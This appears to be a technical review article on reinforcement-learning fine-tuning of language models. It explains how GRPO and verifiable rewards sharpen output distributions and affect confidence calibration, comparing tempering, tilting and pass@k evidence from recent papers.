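# Distribution sharpening in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models and its effect on confidence

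## Language-model policies, rewards and measures of confidence

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model generates responses to prompts, a reward function scores each response, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a solution matches an answer key. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics, code and other tasks where such a check exists, and it makes models more accurate on them. It also tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs, which researchers call sharpening.

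Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy without making its confidence more useful. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, further trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model that had already undergone reinforcement learning before its release. Average accuracy over seven tasks rose from 78.2% to 80.6%, but the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only about as well as before. Its AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, went from 0.806 to 0.809. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, gave the larger Qwen3-8B similar training. Its average confidence over all its answers, right and wrong, to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

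This matters when a later step depends on the confidence score. Xie and colleagues built a system that answers a trivia question from the model alone when confidence is above a threshold and retrieves documents when confidence is below it. With the released Qwen3-4B-Instruct, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions sent to retrieval only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. No threshold in that range would have let an operator select the more doubtful half of the answers for double-checking.

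### Next-token probabilities and two ways of training them

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software samples one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

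The model's parameters are $\theta$ and its policy is $\pi_\theta$. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability; for a language model, the action is the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A 200-token response in which every token has probability 0.99 has a probability of only about 0.13.

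In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example responses and minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the examples. This is maximum-likelihood estimation, the search for the parameters that make the examples most probable. Suppose that 70 of 100 examples for one prompt continue with "yes" and 30 with "no". If the policy gives "yes" a probability of $q$, the loss is $-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q=0.7$. More generally, the loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the data distribution to the policy. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible policy therefore reproduces the frequencies in the data, which is why Xie and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning naturally promotes calibration, meaning agreement between confidence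 and accuracy.

A $q$ of 0.7 is the frequency of "yes" in the training examples. It is also the probability that "yes" is correct only if the examples have correct answers and resemble the questions the model will face. Training can also make a model overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports image classifiers, trained with this same loss, whose confidence was well above their accuracy. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. In one run on the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, the network overfitted the likelihood while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Maximum likelihood encourages calibrated probabilities, but how close a real model gets has to be measured.

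Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with the policy's own samples. Its objective is the expected reward $J(\theta)$, and the policy gradient gives the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big((r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

The reward of the response is $r(x,y)$, and the baseline $b(x)$ is a number that does not depend on the response. Subtracting the baseline from the reward does not change the expected gradient, because probabilities sum to 1 and so $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero under the policy, but it reduces noise in the gradient estimate. A common choice of baseline is the policy's expected reward on that prompt. The difference $r-b$ then estimates the advantage, which is how much better a response did than the policy's expected score. If a policy solves a problem 30%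 of the time and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a right answer has an advantage of 0.7 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.3. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) interpret the formula as a rule that raises the probability of actions with above-average expected reward and lowers the probability of the rest.

Supervised fine-tuning and reward training both adjust the log-probability of a response. Supervised fine-tuning raises it for every response in the data set. Reward training raises or lowers it in proportion to the advantage, but only for responses that the policy has just sampled. Reward training also has no term that trains the policy's probabilities to match a frequency.

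### The group advantage in GRPO

To compute an advantage one needs the expected reward on the prompt, and nobody knows it in advance. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict it, typically one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy generates a group of $G$ responses (64 in that work), and the group serves as its own yardstick:

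$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With an outcome reward, every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one. If two of eight responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven are right, each right response gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. When all eight receive the same reward, every numerator is zero and the reward contributes no gradient for that prompt.

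For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is largest when half the group is right and shrinks towards either end. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by it gives larger advantages to questions with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong. The advantage of a single right answer among eight rises from 0.875 to 2.65 after the division, while that of a right answer in an evenly split group rises from 0.5 to 1. Bereket and Leskovec describe the result as a biased estimate of the policy gradient. A related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, subtracts the mean reward of the other responses, skips the division and is unbiased. The full GRPO method also clips large changes in token probabilities and adds a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model at the start of training.

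### Five confidence scores

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 interpreted as the probability that the model's answer is correct. At least five kinds are in common use, and they can give different values for the same answer.

Sequence probability is the product $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ defined above, and Ma and colleagues use it as their token-based measure. It is the probability that the policy would produce this exact string, so the probability of a right answer may be split over many wordings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Length also distorts sequence probability. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) sampled several programs per problem from Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and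 compared ways of choosing one. The program with the highest average log-probability per token passed the tests more often than a random pick, but the program with the highest summed log-probability, which is the log of the sequence probability, could do slightly worse than random.

Where a question allows only a few labels, such as the letters of a multiple-choice test, one can compare the labels with each other and ignore everything else. Xie and colleagues divide the probability of the chosen label by the total over the set $\mathcal{Y}$ of allowed ones:

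$$\hat c(y \mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}}\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}$$

If the policy puts 0.30 on "A", 0.10 on "B" and 0.60 on openings such as "The answer", the answer-label probability of A is 0.75. How much this normalisation helps depends on the model. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, it raised Gemma-3-4B's AUROC from 0.457, worse than chance, to 0.788. For GLM-4-9B it made almost no difference on average, and for Qwen3-30B on BoolQ it lowered AUROC from 0.796 to 0.778. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models' label probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of tests when the prompt listed the options by letter. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got worse.

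Open-ended answers have no short list of labels, so researchers ask the model a yes/no question about its answer. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question with its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability of the "true" option, which they named P(True). Xie and colleagues appended "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No" and divided the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This requires only one more token. Reports of its quality conflict. Xie and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.86 with five open models on grade-school mathematics and trivia. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) with three models answering questions about tables, where 0.5 is chance. For Google's Gemini, it reports 0.507 for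 P(True) and 0.812 for a confidence that the model wrote out. Results also depend on the prompt. In the experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt held no worked examples, with typical scores close to 0.5, and improved when it held twenty.

Verbalised confidence is a confidence score that the model writes out as text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to follow an answer with a phrase such as "90% confidence". The method doesn't need the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, so it works with commercial models whose logits are hidden. However, a model can end up writing the same number every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a variant that fixes the text up to "0." and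 averages the ten possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the policy puts 0.6 on the digit 9, 0.3 on 8 and 0.1 on 5, the most likely written score is 0.9 and the average is 0.83.

The fifth score is agreement among samples, or self-consistency. One draws several responses to the same prompt, groups them by final answer and takes the largest group's share, so seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. Drawing several responses multiplies the computation needed for generation. The name is also used for other calculations. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* selects the majority answer, but measures confidence as the mean verbalised score of the responses that gave that answer.

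*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three of the scores on 50 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, using the model gpt-4.1-mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for verbalised confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but verbalised confidence was the best guide to which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, the margins of error are wide and the order could easily change with more data. On AIME problems, where the majority answer was almost always wrong, the researchers could extract a verbalised score in only three of 50 cases, and the average was 0.92. Results for one kind of score on one task are weak evidence about other scores or tasks.

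### Calibration and separation

Guo and colleagues explain calibration with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the departures from this ideal into one number. One sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

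$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidence scores.

Take 100 answers, 70 of them right, and three ways of assigning confidence to them:

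| Confidence on the 70 right answers | Confidence on the 30 wrong answers | ECE (one bin) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.281 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a confidence of 0.95 on every answer, confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.25, and all 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied. With 0.99 on the right answers and 0.96 on the wrong ones, average confidence is 0.981, so ECE gets slightly worse, but a cut-off at 0.97 separates all the wrong answers from the right ones. Someone who read these scores as probabilities would still be badly misled, since every answer scored 0.96 is wrong. In principle, a rule that maps 0.99 to 1 and 0.96 to 0 would make the scores perfect. No such rule can separate right answers from wrong ones when they all have the same score. Lowering the constant score to 0.70 brings ECE to zero, but the user still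 cannot tell which 30 answers to check.

The first row resembles results from a real model. For a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports verbalised confidence at its ceiling on 97.7% of questions, with 57.2% of the answers right and an AUROC of 0.554. A measure computed from the model's token probabilities in a single pass reached an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions, so the model's output distribution held information that its verbalised confidence did not contain.

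ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Ten bins of equal width put confidences of 0.96 and 0.99 in the same bin, which gives the 0.281 in the table. Kadavath and colleagues and Xie and colleagues instead use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. The 30 errors would then fill three bins that contain no correct answers, and ECE would be 0.295.

ECE changes with accuracy, which is a bigger problem for any comparison before and after training. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$. Its ECE is $|a-q|$. If training raises accuracy from 70% to 80% while every answer keeps a confidence of 0.95, ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.15, although the confidence scores are as uninformative as before. Real models show the same effect, with a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in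 accuracy and the difference in ECE across 40 comparisons between pairs of models. Ma and colleagues report a variant, positive calibration error, that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It separates overconfidence from underconfidence, but it also falls from 0.25 to 0.15 in the constant-confidence example. Yang and colleagues propose comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which makes their accuracies equal. In their experiments, this kept a median of 78% of the questions.

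AUROC does not have this weakness, since changing the ratio of right to wrong answers does not affect it as long as the scores within each group keep the same distribution. But AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it would also stay the same if every score on a test moved from around 0.5 to around 0.99 in the same order.

### Accuracy over repeated samples

ECE and AUROC describe confidence. Pass@k describes what a policy can reach in several attempts: it is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. One might estimate $p$ from a few samples and insert it, but Chen and colleagues show that this gives a biased result. They generate $n\ge k$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average the following quantity over the problems:

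$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct sample. With ten samples, two of them correct, and $k=5$, the formula gives 0.78, while the simple substitution gives 0.67. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the samples must be independent draws from the model for the same prompt.

A model can solve many more problems when it is allowed more attempts. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Because pass@k counts rare successes, it can also differ between policies that have the same single-sample accuracy. For example, a policy that solves each of two problems half the time has an accuracy of 50%, as does one that always solves the first problem and never the second. With ten attempts per problem, the first policy reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%.

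Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off when choosing the sampling temperature, higher values of which spread out next-token probabilities. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, a temperature of 0.2 was best for one attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts.

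## What sharpening means, and whether reward training does more

Researchers disagree about what RLVR adds to a language model. Some hold that it only sharpens, so that the model more often gives correct answers it already gave sometimes. Others hold that the reward supplies something the model could not get by concentrating on its own most probable outputs. Part of the disagreement arises because different papers use "sharpening" for different operations.

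### Likelihood maximisation, tempering and tilting

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that tilts a base model toward responses it is more certain of. They measure certainty with a self-reward, a score computed from the base model alone with no outside feedback. In their main case the self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response, and a fully sharpened model always gives the most probable one:

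$$\hat\pi(x)=\arg\max_{y}\,\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Huang and colleagues give a computational reason why sharpening can help even though it adds no information to the model. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. A model's most probable response can therefore be a good one that it seldom samples. They found that correct responses from the small model Phi-3.5-mini to competition mathematics problems had noticeably higher probabilities than wrong ones. They also drew 50 responses per prompt from seven models on six tasks and kept the response with the highest self-reward. This often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

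Tempering goes only part of the way to the peak. It raises every response's probability to a power $\alpha$ above 1 and divides by the total:

$$\pi_{\alpha}(y \mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

If one response is twice as probable as another, raising both probabilities to the power of 4 makes it 16 times as probable. As the power $\alpha$ grows, the tempered policy approaches one that always gives the most probable response.

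Tilting brings in a reward. It multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by an exponential of the reward and renormalises:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

The tilted policy is the exact optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, in which the optimiser maximises expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

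$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Writing the KL divergence as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under $\pi$ and replacing $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ with $Z\pi^{*}$ turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ is the only optimum. A smaller KL coefficient $\beta$ gives the reward more weight. At $\beta=0$ the optimum is no longer unique, because any policy that gives only top-reward responses is optimal, however it divides its probability among them.

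Tempering is a special case of tilting. If the reward is $\log\pi_{\text{base}}$ and the reference is the base model, the formula gives $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to the power $1+1/\beta$, so a $\beta$ of one third gives a power of 4. RLVR differs from tempering because its reward comes from an answer check, which can give full reward to a response that the base model rarely produces.

### A four-output example

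Suppose that a base model has four possible outputs for a prompt. Two are correct, and the most probable output is wrong.

| Output | Base model | Tempered, power 4 | Tilted, KL coefficient 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (most probable) | 0.50 | 0.879 | 0.020 |
| Correct A | 0.30 | 0.114 | 0.652 |
| Correct B | 0.15 | 0.007 | 0.326 |
| Wrong (rare) | 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| **Accuracy** | **0.45** | **0.12** | **0.98** |

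Tempering here raises each of the four probabilities to the fourth power and divides by the sum of the results, 0.0711. The most probable wrong answer starts at 0.50, whose fourth power is 0.0625, so its probability rises to 0.88. Accuracy drops from 0.45 to 0.12, and likelihood maximisation would reduce it to zero.

For the tilted policy, the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, so the exponential factors are $e^{4}$, about 54.6, and 1. The weights of A and B become 16.4 and 8.2, while the two wrong outputs keep 0.50 and 0.05. Dividing the combined weight of A and B by the total of 25.1 gives an accuracy of 0.98.

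Both operations concentrate the distribution. Tempering raises the largest probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and tilting raises it to 0.65. Whether tempering helps depends on which output was most probable at the start. If A had started with 0.50 and the wrong answer with 0.30, tempering with the same power of 4 would have raised accuracy from 0.65 to 0.89.

The two policies also weight the correct answers differently. A was twice as probable as B in the base model. Tempering makes A 16 times as probable as B, whereas tilting, which gives the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, keeps the ratio at 2 to 1 because both outputs earn the same reward. If reward training eliminates the less common of two correct solutions, the cause must therefore be the training algorithm, or a missing or very weak KL penalty.

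Neither operation can give probability to an output that had none. The word "sharpening" can refer to two claims about reward training. The first is that it does roughly what tempering does. The second is that it solves only problems that the base model could also solve given enough attempts. The tilted policy in the table contradicts the first claim but is consistent with the second, because it gives probability only to outputs the base model could already produce.

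### Why a lower temperature does not temper whole responses

Sampling software has a temperature setting $\tau$. It raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and renormalises before drawing the token. A temperature of 0.25 looks as though it should give the power-4 distribution, but Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that it does not. Let $z$ range over all possible continuations after token $t$. The two methods weight a candidate token as follows:

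$$\text{tempering: }\sum_{z}\pi(y_{\le t},z)^{\alpha}\qquad\qquad\text{low temperature: }\Big(\sum_{z}\pi(y_{\le t},z)\Big)^{\alpha}$$

Tempering raises the probability of each complete response to a power, then sums the results for all responses that share a given next token. Low-temperature sampling sums the probabilities before raising the total to a power, so it favors a token with many continuations even if each of them is improbable.

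Lowering the temperature for each token can give very different results from tempering the distribution over whole responses, as a variant of Karan and Du's example shows. Suppose a model has three two-token responses: "ac" with probability 0.40, "bc" with 0.30 and "bd" with 0.30. The first token is "a" with probability 0.40 and "b" with 0.60. At a temperature of 0.25, "a" gets a weight of $0.4^4=0.0256$ and "b" gets $0.6^4=0.1296$. The probability of "ac", the most probable response, therefore falls from 0.40 to 0.16, and the other two rise to 0.42 each. Tempering whole responses with power 4 gives "ac" a weight of 0.0256 and the other two a combined weight of $2\times0.3^4=0.0162$, so the probability of "ac" rises to 0.61.

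*Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) credits Ji and colleagues with expressing the tempered weight as the low-temperature weight times a factor for the quality of the possible continuations, which is the sum of $\pi(z \mid y_{\le t})^{\alpha}$ over them. The factor equals 1 for "a", which has a single continuation, and $2\times0.5^4=0.125$ for "b". It can't be computed exactly for a long solution because the sum includes every possible continuation.

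### Tempered sampling compared with GRPO

Karan and Du approximate the tempered distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose normaliser is unknown. Their sampler writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and generates a new continuation from there. It accepts or rejects the new version by comparing the tempered probabilities of the old and new versions, with a correction for how likely the sampler is to propose each one. After ten of these steps, it moves to the next block. The procedure uses no training and no answer key, but on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

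They compared it with GRPO training on the MATH training problems. The figures below show the single-answer accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics. HumanEval is a programming test.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Tempered sampling, power 4 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
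| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH-500, GRPO gained 28.9 points and tempered sampling gained 25.2. Tempered sampling also kept more variety. Its pass@k was higher than GRPO's at every $k$ greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large $k$. GRPO's responses clustered at the highest likelihoods under the base model.

The table also shows that changing the temperature alone recovered 19.4 points, so much of GRPO's advantage on this benchmark came from comparing it with a poorly sampled base model. Karan and Du's largest margin for tempered sampling over GRPO was 59.8 points, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which had been through post-training. But that GRPO run raised MATH-500 accuracy only from 40.0% to 40.6% and lowered HumanEval accuracy from 21.3% to 13.4%, so it was a poor example of what reward training can do.

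These results show that tempering alone can produce large gains where the model's most probable answers are mostly right. They don't show that GRPO works by tempering, or what happens on problems where the most probable answer is wrong.

### Four objectives in one training procedure

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested this directly. They kept the reinforcement-learning procedure the same and changed only the reward and the policy toward which the KL term pulls:

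| Objective | Reward | KL term | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Match with the answer key | None | Any policy that gives only top-reward responses |
| Tilted sampling | Match with the answer key | Toward $\pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha}$, coefficient $\beta$ | Proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha}\,e^{r/\beta}$ |
| Distribution sharpening | $\log\pi_{\text{base}}$ | None | The most probable response |
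| Tempered sampling | None | Toward $\pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha}$, coefficient 1 | Proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha}$ |

They started from three models that had already been through instruction tuning. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained for 500 steps on the MATH problems and then took MATH-500 and Minerva, another mathematics test. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 trained for 1,000 steps on a harder collection and took AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). For comparison, Mittal and colleagues also ran Karan and Du's sampler and beam search, which extends the few most probable partial responses in parallel. Single-answer accuracy in per cent was:

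| Method | Llama 3B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 3B, MATH-500 | Qwen3 4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3 4B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3 4B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2 | 58.3 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Tempered sampler, power 4 | 46.3 | 65.8 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| Beam search | 44.8 | 69.2 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Distribution sharpening, best checkpoint | 40.9 | 63.5 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Distribution sharpening, last checkpoint | 1.9 | 19.6 | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
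| Task reward, last checkpoint | 51.5 | 66.9 | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

The sampling methods came close to reward training on MATH-500, and beam search beat it for Qwen2.5. On the contest problems, the sampling methods barely improved scores, while reward training added 4.6 to 11.4 points. We would expect this pattern from the four-output example if the most probable answer is usually right on the easier MATH-500 and often wrong on the harder contest problems.

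Distribution sharpening collapses because sequence probability shrinks with length, which gives short responses an advantage whatever they contain. During training, response length and entropy (a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability) fell steadily. The likelihood reward kept rising, so the optimiser was working and the problem was the objective.

Mittal and colleagues checked this with a fixed-length version, in which the model generates the same number of tokens for every response and the reward covers all of them, including any after the end marker. Stopping early then brings no advantage. Fixing the length raised MATH-500 accuracy under distribution sharpening at the last checkpoint from 19.6% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5 and from 1.9% to 44.5% for Llama. It changed accuracy under task-reward training by about one point. Sharpening still scored about six points below task-reward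 training on both models. It also reduced coverage, with Qwen2.5's pass@16 falling from 87.5% before training to 79.6%.

Qwen3-4B ended at 23.0% on AIME 2024 when trained toward a tempered target with a power of 4 and no task reward. Adding the reward with a KL coefficient of 0.0001, which makes the reward dominate, raised the final score to 40.1%. With the same coefficient and a power of 1, which leaves the reference untempered, the final score was 45.3%.

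Two details in the full results favour tempering more than the headline comparison does. First, at a power of 1 the tempered distribution is the base distribution, so the sampler should match ordinary sampling, but it scored 22.4% instead of 29.5% on AIME 2024, and 47.7% instead of 58.3% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5. Something in the implementation or the settings apparently lowers its accuracy, and within the sampler a power of 4 did better than a power of 1 on all three contests. Second, a policy trained toward a power of 1.25, with no task reward, reached 35.2% on AIME 2024 and 15.3% on HMMT. That is half of the task reward's gain on AIME 2024 and most of it on HMMT, though the policy gained less than a point on AIME 2025. These fractions are rough because an AIME year has only 30 problems, but they suggest that sharpening can help on hard problems.

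Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion with models that had only been pretrained. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and ran the tempered sampler on the base model with Karan and Du's settings. On MATH-500 the sampler raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5% and GRPO raised it to 84.4%, so the sampler's gain was 18% of GRPO's. The figure was 19% for Qwen3-8B-Base and 27% for Llama-3.2-3B. On AIME the sampler brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

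Those fractions are far below the 87% implied by Karan and Du's table. One reason is that Zhang and colleagues sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6, which already provides some of the benefit of tempering. Measured from the low-temperature row of their table, Karan and Du's sampler recovered 61% of the remaining gain, so the baseline explains only part of the gap. Different models and training data presumably explain more of it. Better samplers could also recover more of the gain. A 2026 follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, *Reasoning with Sampling*, reports better results from restarting the text at positions of high next-token entropy instead of at random ones.

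Zhang and colleagues also looked for the tokens responsible for the GRPO model's gain. They ran the base and GRPO models side by side on 120 AIME problems. They kept the base model's sampled token where the two models agreed on the most probable next token, and used the GRPO model's token where they disagreed. About 4% of tokens came from the GRPO model, and accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the GRPO model's 19.3%. In a control, they forced the GRPO model's usual first word, "Alright", and then used the base model's most probable token at each disagreement. This reached only 14.7%. At the positions where the models disagreed, the better token was often not the base model's most probable one, and sharpening the base distribution would make it even less likely.

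Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" and letting it generate the rest raised its accuracy to 13.2%. This increase is about a third of the gain from GRPO, and it came from behavior the base model was already capable of.

### Which problems a model can solve before and after training

The evidence for the claim about enough attempts comes mainly from pass@k results. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and image-based problems. For mathematics they used pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, while the starting models for code and images had already been post-trained. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and then overtook them on every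 mathematics benchmark. Results for code and images were similar. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$.

In a separate run on the Omni-MATH problems, accuracy on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, which means the base model gave their tokens fairly high probabilities. The perplexity analysis covers only two AIME problems with 16 responses each, so it is an illustration at best.

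Two further checks by Yue and colleagues provide stronger evidence. The first tested whether the trained model falls behind at large $k$ only because it samples too narrowly. They raised its temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, and its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. The second check measured a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Its pass@k curve was well above the base model's throughout, so comparing pass@k curves can detect an expansion in the problems a model can solve.

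Later results for ordinary RLVR mostly agree. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the GRPO model led by 8 to 10 points up to 64 attempts, but at 256 the two models were nearly equal, at 61.4% and 61.6%. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary RLVR changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 points across five starting models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a gain up to 16 attempts and a loss at 64 for a single Qwen3-14B checkpoint. The experiment was small, although the write-up describes it as decisive. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterward, using greedy decoding. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but it already solved them 23.5% of the time on a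 single try, so they were not far beyond its ability.

Two reports of expansion do not contradict Yue and colleagues, because they measured success within 16 or 32 attempts, fewer than the number at which the curves crossed in Zhang and colleagues' data. In Mittal and colleagues' experiment, task-reward training raised Qwen3-4B's pass@16 from 45.6% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 and from 21.1% to 32.2% on HMMT. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@32 when reinforcement learning starts directly from a pretraining checkpoint. Reinforcement learning produced only sharpening when it followed supervised fine-tuning on the same questions.

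Cai and colleagues do report that models solved more problems within 256 attempts after training, but their method includes outside help. They sample each problem 256 times to find those the model almost never solves, have a teacher model write solutions to 20 of them, fine-tune on these solutions and then run GRPO. They add a teacher because the model learns nothing from a GRPO group whose responses are all wrong, and with a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, a group of eight contains a correct response less than 1% of the time. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the starting models'. Like the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, these models had seen solutions they did not produce themselves, so the result is weak evidence about reward training alone.

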